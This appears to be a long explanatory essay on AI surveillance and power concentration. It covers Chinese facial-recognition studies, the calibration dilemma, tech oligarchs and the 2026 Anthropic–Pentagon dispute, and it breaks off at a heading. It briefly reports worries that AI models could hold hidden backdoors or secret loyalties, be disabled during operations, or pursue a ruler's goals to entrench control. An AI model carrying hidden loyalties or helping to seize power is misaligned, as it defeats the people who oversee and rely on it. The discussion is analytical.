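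Sania and colleagues make a more modest claim about existing systems. They argue that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible, though AI doesn't create these practices. This can happen in a democracy too, without robot soldiers or a plan to seize power.

### 6. Would the concentration last?

Power has often become concentrated and then spread out again. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment (a lasting loss of people's influence over the future) will follow. Anyone who predicts such an outcome must also explain how the concentrated power would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely also carries risks, since widely distributed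 AI may be harder to monitor.

There are many ways to correct a concentration of power. Voters can remove a leader, courts can block an order, officials can resign, workers can strike, and crowds can protest. Insiders can turn on a ruler, or the ruler can die without an accepted successor. Anyone who argues that domination could last has to account for all of these.

Surveillance by itself weakens some of them. It can help a ruler find the organizers of a strike, the officers behind a plot, and judges with secrets he can exploit. But it doesn't grow crops or run factories, and a ruler who knows exactly who is angry still has to respond. An honest election can still remove him if opponents are willing to run and people are willing to vote for them.

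Forethought's replies to this problem rely on much more than surveillance:

- AI workers could replace strikers and uncooperative officials, so civil disobedience would lose its force. In Davidson's view, this could have changed the outcome in Ghana, where the new rulers needed the rest of society to cooperate.
- A ruler could later replace even the allies who helped him take power, leaving nobody close enough to betray him.
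- A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals answer less to their citizens.
- AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future, which might solve the problem of succession.

These replies would be strong if AI could do nearly all of a country's work and fighting, because most of the usual ways to correct a government depend on people withholding labor or obedience. The replies are weak where AI has replaced only the people who watch cameras, because the government still needs farmers, nurses, soldiers and engineers, and all of them can stop cooperating.

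Strict enforcement could also entrench a government whose officials follow the law. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. He worried that AI systems designed to uphold existing law might prevent a similar break that later generations would welcome. Davidson agreed that a simple version of the rule could lock in too much, and said that a country that automates its government and army will have decided in advance which side those systems will be on in a constitutional crisis.

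## Does AI surveillance keep governments in power?

Most governments that use AI surveillance have stayed in power, but they might have survived without it. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, had ruled for more than sixty years before its police began buying facial recognition on a large scale. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the software, so they measure narrower things, such as how often people protest or how many activists the police arrest. Most of the evidence comes from China, where records show that local governments adopted the technology at different times.

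### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined two sets of Chinese records. The first, compiled from news reports, lists 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The second covers almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and makers of facial recognition software. In one of those 28,023 contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

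Beraja and colleagues found that officials buy this software in response to unrest. They compared prefectures, which usually consist of a city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the claim that AI lets fewer people watch a population.

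But if police buy the most AI in the places with the most unrest, those places may still have more protests than others even if the AI prevents many of them. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police buy. From 18 measurements, including rainfall, wind and thunder, they identified the conditions that tended to accompany local unrest when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

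In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather that was one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by more than half where the police had built up both AI and cameras, but cameras without AI made no difference.

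Prefectures with more police AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers tested several other explanations. If buying AI were just a sign of a rich or well-run local government, AI in public hospitals, schools and banks should have had a similar effect, but it had no significant effect. Recent unrest did not change the effect of the weather, and neither did local leaders' chances of promotion, which might have given them more reason to keep order.

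This is fairly good evidence that police AI reduces unrest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated reduction is a quarter, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about half. The estimate describes how much AI seems to limit the surge in unrest when conditions favor protest, not how much it reduces total unrest. When the weather was ordinary, prefectures with more AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest, probably because police buy equipment in response to trouble. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

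### Fear or identification?

ChinaFile, an online magazine that analyzed Chinese procurement notices, warns that purchases don't reliably show which surveillance systems officials install or how well they use them. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who has interviewed security personnel around the world, told Olvera that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are. Software that barely works could still deter people from protesting if they believe it works.

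Fear of being watched does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. People can see cameras but not the software behind them, so if fear were enough, cameras alone should have reduced unrest, and they did not. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, helps explain why. The study used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. The most heavily monitored spots had fewer protests, but only within about 200 meters, and some protests may have moved a few hundred meters away. Camera density had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city.

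Cities with facial recognition did have fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The paper argues that the software lets police find organizers and stop them before a protest grows. In the threshold model described earlier, this is like detaining the person who would have gone first. The result is only a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also police protests more harshly in other ways. But it is consistent with the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras do little to reduce protest across a city unless police can identify the people they record.

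### What the sellers gain

The companies that sell facial recognition to the police also become more productive. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten extra products were for commercial customers.

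Police contracts bring in money and give companies access to large amounts of government data, which they can also use to develop products for shops and offices. This is a more likely explanation for the gains than political connections, which a company may need to win a contract at a tense time, because companies that won contracts from other government agencies in equally restive places gained much less.

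Police contracts also made a company three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. This was a large increase from a very low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

*AI-tocracy* describes a possible cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, their purchases help companies improve it, and the improved AI helps prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues found evidence for each link, but they did not show that police control grows stronger each time the cycle repeats. They also studied only facial recognition companies, so they can't tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

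### More arrests, less welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier stage of Chinese surveillance to test the idea that a ruler who can identify determined opponents will arrest them and spend less on keeping everyone else content.

Xu's evidence comes from the Golden Shield, China's national police surveillance system. The first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If a petitioner on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. A second phase added street cameras, beginning in about 660 pilot counties.

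Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in those that didn't. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by an extra 4 to 12 percent, depending on the statistical method. In an average county with the system, it grew by about 29 million yuan more than in counties without it, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less. Welfare spending did not fall, but Xu calculates that the lost growth in welfare, education and farm spending was too large for the extra security spending alone to explain.

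The camera program nearly doubled the number of political prisoners in pilot counties. Police detained about 0.1 more activists per county each year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13. Across 660 counties, that comes to roughly 63 more prisoners a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the data come from human rights groups, which can't know of every case. Even so, the number is tiny for a country of more than a billion people, as one would expect if police were picking out individuals.

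The evidence on public services is weaker for the camera program. Pilot counties produced about 5 percent less grain and about 11 percent less oil crops than one would otherwise expect. Xu sees this as a sign that officials neglected farming. But counties that tested urban cameras may have been losing farmland to new buildings, and Xu's adjustments for local industry don't fully rule that out.

By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or people may have learned to avoid surveillance, but Xu's data can't show which. Much of the system predates modern facial recognition, so the results show that linked databases and cameras can help a government find its opponents. AI presumably makes the search easier.

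### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can help a government suppress its opponents, at least in the short run, but they doubt that it can predict who in a whole population will become a threat. As with facial recognition, lowering the threshold for an alert catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software can't remove it.

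As with the pickpockets in Jack Ma's speech, the problem is worse because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99 percent of each group correctly. It flags nearly all the real threats (10 × 0.99 = 9.9), but also about 10,000 innocent people (999,990 × 0.01). Only about one in 1,000 people it flags is a real threat. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or investigate them and antagonize thousands of people.

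Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second check can, however. Suppose another system of equal accuracy, whose errors have nothing to do with those of the original, examines only the people already flagged. It clears 99 percent of the innocent ones and keeps 99 percent of the real threats:

| Independent checks | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
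|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

The second check cuts false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and rules out almost none of the people the police are looking for.

A second check helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that the second system wrongly flags someone the first wrongly flagged. The number of innocent people still under suspicion is then 10,000 × *q*. If the errors are independent, *q* is 0.01 and 100 people remain. If *q* is 0.5, 5,000 remain. Running the same software on the same records again makes *q* equal to 1, so all 10,000 remain.

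Different sources of data often make errors about identity independently, so one can correct another. If a camera mistakes a woman for a wanted activist, her phone's location may show that she was somewhere else. It is harder to correct errors about intentions. A journalist who interviews dissidents may look suspicious in phone, travel and payment records, so each additional database seems to confirm the original mistake. Systems trained on the same past arrests may also reproduce any police prejudice that influenced those arrests.

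More checks therefore help police identify people much more than they help predict what people will do. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction. They accept that AI can confirm a known suspect's identity, but they think it is far less reliable at finding dangerous people among millions whom the police have no grounds to suspect.

### Does cheap review solve the problem?

Police can also have people check the alerts, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this would create a bottleneck and take away the speed that made AI attractive. The severity of the bottleneck depends on how often the system scans the population. If an officer needs half an hour for each alert, 10,000 false alarms take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A force that scans a million people once a year could easily manage this, but one that scans them every day and gets 10,000 new false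 alarms each time would need 625 officers working eight-hour days.

Language models could do much of this work. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of those the company considered "harmful", partly to predict what they would do next. The documents show what the company hoped to do but don't prove that it succeeded.

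If such models work well enough, they could remove the bottleneck at little cost. But they might not remove the errors, because a language model that reads the same misleading file as the original system may reach the same wrong conclusion.

A government can also reduce the harm from errors by matching its response to the level of risk. It might quietly watch all 10,000 people the system flags, question the 100 who fail a second check, and arrest only those against whom officers find further evidence. The dilemma is worst when a single threshold automatically triggers a severe punishment.

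### Rulers who tolerate mistakes or know their opponents

Some rulers may not mind arresting innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false arrests teach citizens that obedience won't keep them safe. But in their example, an innocent person has a 1 percent chance of being flagged and a real opponent has a 99 percent chance, so someone who cares only about staying out of prison still has good reason to obey.

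Their stronger point is that false arrests make people angry. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy, perhaps because no human agent was intruding on their lives. This suggests that a government can watch people digitally without provoking much resentment, but it doesn't show that mistaken arrests would provoke as little.

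Mass arrests also harm a ruler in other ways. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu notes that indiscriminate repression can damage the economy, bring foreign sanctions and divide the elite, which is why stable dictatorships seldom use it. A ruler who tolerates false arrests can set a lower threshold and miss fewer opponents, but at some point the arrests themselves threaten the government.

Tracking known opponents avoids most of the problem of false positives. Police can stop a blacklisted petitioner from traveling to Beijing by matching an identity number, without predicting who might protest. Even when they look for new suspects, they don't have to start with a million people, because ordinary police work can narrow the search enough to make the software useful. Suppose they examine 1,000 contacts of a known organizer, and ten are helping to plan a protest. A 99 percent accurate system would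 flag an average of 9.9 planners and 1 percent of the 990 innocent people, which is also 9.9, so half the people it flags would be planners.

The calibration dilemma therefore hardly applies to the kind of repression Xu describes. But a government that watches only known opponents and their contacts is still vulnerable to people who have no record of dissent and no link to those opponents.

### Health codes and blank paper

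Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma leads to "threshold whiplash", where a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

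In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel there to protest. Officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. The officials deliberately targeted these people, and the red codes let them block the protesters without arresting them. The episode showed the public that officials could abuse the system, and it illustrates how easily a government can turn a tool built for one purpose against known opponents.

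In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without forbidden words. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of its pandemic rules on December 7. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened.

The White Paper protests show that extensive surveillance can't prevent every large protest. They are weaker evidence of threshold whiplash, because Beijing loosened its health policy but not its political control. People were angry about nearly three years of lockdowns, which would have been hard to bear even if every health code had been correct. The government also faced economic strain, so it may have had reasons besides the protests for loosening the policy.

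Surveillance companies can adapt to new forms of protest too. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes cameras from the Chinese company Dahua that could detect a banner. The White Paper protests followed an October 2022 protest in which a man hung anti-government banners from a Beijing bridge. It isn't known whether police had banner detection there.

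### Iran and the limits of fear

After protests led by women in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law by appearing in public without a hijab. Many women still went without one. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, in the largest demonstrations since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

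False alarms were probably not the main reason the cameras failed. When protest is common, most of the people a system flags are real protesters. If 100,000 of a million people are ready to protest, a system that is 99 percent accurate flags 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 others. More than nine in ten alerts are correct, but the police can't arrest 99,000 people.

Lian addresses this difficulty in a later article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). The Journal of Democracy summarizes its argument as "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out repression can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran, the cameras did not prevent the revolt, and the government's survival still depended on gunmen, enough of whom obeyed.

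Anastasopoulos and Lian also use Iran to illustrate the "panopticon bluff", in which a government, like Bentham's inspector, gains obedience when people believe it sees more than it does. This compliance can collapse once people see the system make mistakes or see others break the rules unpunished. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan similarly argue that surveillance in China encourages people to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

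The bluff can't explain all the results in the Chinese studies. Police who use the software to detain organizers may prevent a protest even if nobody else has heard of the system.

### Which governments does the evidence describe?

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Both sides accept that AI helps police identify particular people, and both treat large-scale, indiscriminate repression as damaging to the ruler. Xu also argues that arresting determined opponents early can prevent large protests that might threaten a dictator's survival. But Xu measured arrests and spending, and Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest, so neither study tested whether surveillance can stop a mass revolt.

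Xu, like Beraja and colleagues, describes everyday control in a strong, stable dictatorship, where most protests are local and police can single out activists. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar wealth, which could pay for other ways of buying support. Anastasopoulos and Lian are most convincing about national crises, when anger spreads to people the police had no reason to watch. A government could prevent small protests for years and still be unable to stop a large one. A large protest might even be more likely to surprise it, because small protests would have warned it that people were unhappy.

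China's results may not carry over to weaker states that buy its equipment. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance to the combination of technology and the Communist Party's organization. Other governments can improve their surveillance by importing Chinese hardware, but they can't import the party's organization. Many are still buying the hardware, and Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

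In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compare importing countries worldwide and find that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. These countries' political institutions tend to deteriorate around the same time. The researchers explained in the Taipei Times (2024) that they think both result from a government's attempt to gain more control, rather than the imports causing the decline. Such an attempt may also include weakening elections and importing weapons.

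They did find suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that import a lot of this technology during unrest are less likely than similar countries to become mature democracies. But these governments use several methods of control at once, so the comparison can't show how much the AI contributes. According to Olvera's account of the data, weak democracies deteriorated whether they bought from China or the United States, while mature democracies that imported surveillance AI did not.

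## Who gains the power: the state, the company or its owner?

The studies of China and its customers measured what surveillance does for governments. But private companies build many of these systems, and those companies or their owners may gain power too.

Critics of AI surveillance often fail to separate three claims: that it strengthens the state, the vendor, or the person who controls the vendor. The claims are easiest to tell apart when these parties disagree. Suppose a mayor wants to use a city's plate readers to follow a political rival. If the police can run the search without asking anyone, the state has the power. If the vendor can block the search or shut off the cameras, it has some power over the city. If the vendor's founder can order the shutdown even though the board and most other shareholders object, part of that power belongs to the founder personally.

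The evidence is strongest for the state. Chinese facial recognition companies also gained from police contracts, but Beraja and colleagues measured those gains in software products and exports, which can grow without giving a company any say in what the police do.

### What makes a rich person an oligarch?

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen gives a detailed account of the owner's power. She starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as "actors who command and control massive concentrations of material resources" that they can use to defend or increase their wealth and exclusive social position.

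Winters separates oligarchs from capitalists by how they use their money. Building a factory is an economic use, even though the factory may have political effects. Oligarchs use money politically to get richer, for example by paying lobbyists to save a tax break. They also differ from other elites, such as generals and judges, who can be powerful without being rich.

Winters describes four main types of oligarchy:

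- Warlords each use their own armed force and compete with one another.
- Ruling oligarchs also use force, but they govern together through shared institutions.
- In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler controls the force and protects the other oligarchs' wealth. Winters places Indonesia under Suharto near this type.
- Civil oligarchs give up force and rely on the law to protect their property. They put most of their political effort into avoiding taxes.

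Cohen argues that technology founders are a hybrid. In a discussion published by Harvard Kennedy School, she said they pay taxes, testify in Congress and have no armies, but rule "like petty despots" on their own platforms.

Part of their power comes from voting rights. Founders who sell shares to the public normally give up some control, but Cohen says that many technology founders kept more than half the votes. One way to do this is to issue two classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares. If each of her shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, she has 100 votes and can outvote the other shareholders, who have 90 in total.

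The rest of the power comes from the services the companies supply. Cohen compares them to a highway system or a water grid because so many other activities depend on them. People who dislike the owner can't easily go without them.

Cohen also argues that these founders, despite their talk of deregulation, need a strong and wealthy state because they depend on it to enrich themselves. Surveillance is an example, since alerts are of little use without police to act on them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who took part in the same discussion, said the United States seemed to be moving toward an arrangement like Russia's, in which every business needs a protector in government or organized crime. An owner in that position may have great power over the public but could lose it if his protector turned against him.

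Cohen calls her account speculative. It explains how founders could hold power but doesn't measure how much they have.

### What Ellison controls

Ellison fits this account only in part. He owns roughly 40 percent of Oracle, which has a single class of shares. His stake is usually enough to win a vote because many small shareholders don't vote, but the other shareholders could outvote him if they united.

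Oracle supplies hospitals as well as intelligence agencies. In 2022 it bought Cerner, one of the largest suppliers of electronic patient records to American hospitals. Hospitals would find Oracle hard to replace, because moving millions of records is slow and risky. But Oracle may use the records only as federal health privacy law and its contracts with the hospitals allow. Ellison would need the government's cooperation to merge such records into the single national file he proposed in 2001.

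Oracle's data centers give it a different kind of influence, because it can affect who gets scarce computing power. Ma reports that OpenAI agreed in September 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI also signed deals with Oracle and SoftBank for new data centers in its Stargate project. Oracle could seriously harm a customer by cutting off its access, but it can't decide what OpenAI's models do, and it relies on OpenAI to keep paying.

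That same month, President Trump signed an order allowing American investors to take over TikTok's US business, and said Ellison and Oracle would play a "big" role. The sale closed in January 2026, with Oracle taking 15 percent. Oracle's planned oversight of the app's algorithm could give the company influence over what many Americans watch, but a 15 percent stake doesn't let Ellison set the algorithm alone. Oracle also needed the president's approval for this role, the kind of dependence on the state that Cohen describes.

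Ellison's son David has run Paramount, which owns CBS, since a merger in August 2025 that the family helped finance. The family can therefore choose who runs a national news network. This gives the family a way to influence public opinion, but no access to police cameras or patient records.

Paramount and Oracle are separate companies, so a study of either one would miss the family's combined influence. Cohen said in the Harvard discussion that antitrust law is "not personal", because the government brings a case against a company, not its owner's whole fortune. Still, contracts, privacy law and other investors would make it hard for Ellison to combine the data these companies hold. Money hasn't always brought him political success either; his plan for a national identity card failed.

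### Do tech billionaires weaken democracy?

In *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, the economist Wim Naudé (2025) argues that billionaires erode democracy, especially those who made their money in technology. He says they gain political influence through their platforms and control over society through surveillance. Technology billionaires made up 3 percent of the world's billionaires in 2001 and more than 13 percent in 2024.

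Naudé compares the ten places with the most billionaires. Over the past decade, their number of billionaires rose while their average score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index fell. The table below gives his figures and his assessment of each place, along with the number of billionaires per million people, calculated from rounded populations:

| Place | Billionaires, 2024 | Per million people | Democracy over 20 years |
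|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 67 | 8.9 | Collapse |
| United States | 813 | 2.4 | Significant erosion |
| Canada | 67 | 1.6 | Stable |
| Germany | 132 | 1.6 | Stable |
| Italy | 73 | 1.2 | Stress or minor erosion |
| Russia | 120 | 0.8 | Consolidated autocracy |
| United Kingdom | 55 | 0.8 | Minor stress |
| Brazil | 69 | 0.3 | Significant erosion |
| China | 406 | 0.3 | Established autocracy |
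| India | 200 | 0.1 | Severe erosion |

Naudé calls the correlation strong, but it can't show that billionaires caused the decline. Anything else that grew over the same decade, such as smartphone ownership, would also correlate with falling scores. The average is also weighted by population, and China and India have about three quarters of the people it covers. A one-point fall in India moves the average more than four times as far as a one-point fall in the United States.

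The comparison also leaves out places with few billionaires, where democracy may have declined just as much. Naudé cites a Freedom House report that global freedom had fallen for 18 years in a row. Democratic decline could also create billionaires, if leaders who weaken democracy then enrich their friends. Naudé thinks the influence runs in both directions.

Germany and Canada fit the theory poorly, because their democracies are stable even though they have more billionaires per person than six of the other eight places. Naudé acknowledges that the number of billionaires may not be what matters. He suggests that democracy suffers most where oligarchs are in digital technology, whereas German and Canadian billionaires are more often in industry, finance and retail.

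His explanation may be right, but he drew it from the same ten cases, so they can't also test it. Russia counts against it, since its best-known oligarchs made their fortunes in oil, gas and metals, and its democracy still failed. The comparison also doesn't measure how much surveillance each government uses, so it can't show whether surveillance helped billionaires gain power.

### Are vendors just contractors?

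The opposing view is that a surveillance vendor is an ordinary contractor. Its customers write the contract and can switch vendors, and both sides must obey the law. On this view, Flock has no more power over a police department than the company that supplies its patrol cars.

A town that has moved money from police salaries to cameras, as Jersey Village did, can't quickly switch back to officers. But the contractor view holds as long as the customer can overrule the vendor in the end. A dispute tested this in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans.

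### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

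In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

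Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Amodei argued that restricting AI to lawful uses would not be enough, because the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch.

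Trump and Hegseth responded on social media the next day. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

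Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's security argument in a March 2 memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Such hidden features resemble the secret loyalties that researchers of AI-enabled coups worry about.

The Pentagon had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which suggests that the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally labeled the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

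### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, but that the government had gone much further and unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public. She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and no one challenged the evidence that the company couldn't access, change or shut down Claude after delivery.

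On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority saw "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

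The judges also emphasized different kinds of limits. Lin noted that the ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and couldn't directly monitor compliance with. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A customer can ignore a contract term and leave the vendor to complain or sue, but can't simply order a model to do what the vendor trained it to refuse. However, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it has a chance to find such refusals and reject the model.

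On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, and the September ruling still stood. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

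The Pentagon could hire someone else, as the contractor view holds. But that view considers only the customer's power to end a contract, and the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. The case offers little evidence about owners' power, because Amodei acted as the company's chief executive and the main rulings did not depend on who held its shares.

### Is a refusal a check on power?

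Guariglia (2026), writing for the civil liberties group EFF in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, argues that the government should not penalize companies that don't want to conduct mass surveillance. He notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes the Pentagon's side. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, he accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Guariglia and Thayer could therefore both accept a company that refuses the government's business, but they disagree about one that sells to the government and sets conditions on use.

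Anthropic's refusal resembles an official's refusal to carry out an order, which is one of the traditional restraints on rulers. The company withheld its help, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying location data or hiring a competitor. Congress could also have settled the matter by passing a law.

Amodei's decision was also an exercise of private power. Nobody elected him, and an executive with the same discretion could refuse to help police investigate one of the company's investors. Other executives would also set different limits. Palantir's manifesto presents helping the military as a moral duty, and Ellison volunteered the idea of constant recording.

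A vendor's refusal to build a mass surveillance system is most effective when the government has few alternatives. If each capable vendor independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, a government with only one vendor to ask has a 50 percent chance of going without the system. With five vendors, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. More competition therefore makes a single refusal less useful as a check on the state. It also reduces each vendor's private power, because a vendor can dictate terms only if the customer has no alternative.

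Vendors that have seen the government punish one of them don't decide independently. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The technology trade association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Both have a commercial interest in limiting the government's power over contractors. But if they are right, executives could still sell mass surveillance freely, while those who refused to sell it would risk losing much of their other business.

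## Can people be watched without giving the watchers too much power?

If one vendor refuses to supply a government with surveillance technology, the government can often find another, so the limits on surveillance can't come mainly from vendors. A city could avoid the danger by putting up no cameras, but it would lose some benefits. Supporters of wide surveillance argue that it solves serious crimes, restrains the police, lets citizens watch the powerful and might prevent a catastrophe.

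### Solving serious crimes

Footage is most clearly useful after a crime. *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the science fiction writer David Brin, collects early examples from Britain. Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes how about a thousand soccer fans rampaged through Newcastle in May 1997. Detectives picked 152 faces from the video, published 80 photographs in local newspapers, and identified them all within days.

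Brin also credits cameras with large falls in crime, including a drop to one seventieth of the former level in parts of King's Lynn. He doesn't compare these areas with any that had no cameras. When Piza and colleagues combined later studies, they found an average reduction of only 13 percent. The Newcastle example is more convincing because it concerns identifying offenders, which cameras can do even when they don't deter anyone.

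The Newcastle detectives didn't need the power to search for anyone at any time. They had a specific crime, place and hour, which a judge could have checked before letting them see the video. Officers who can search whenever they like can also use the system for personal reasons. *Forget the Singularity*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, who is accused of using Flock to find his mistress and her other romantic interests.

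### Supervising the police

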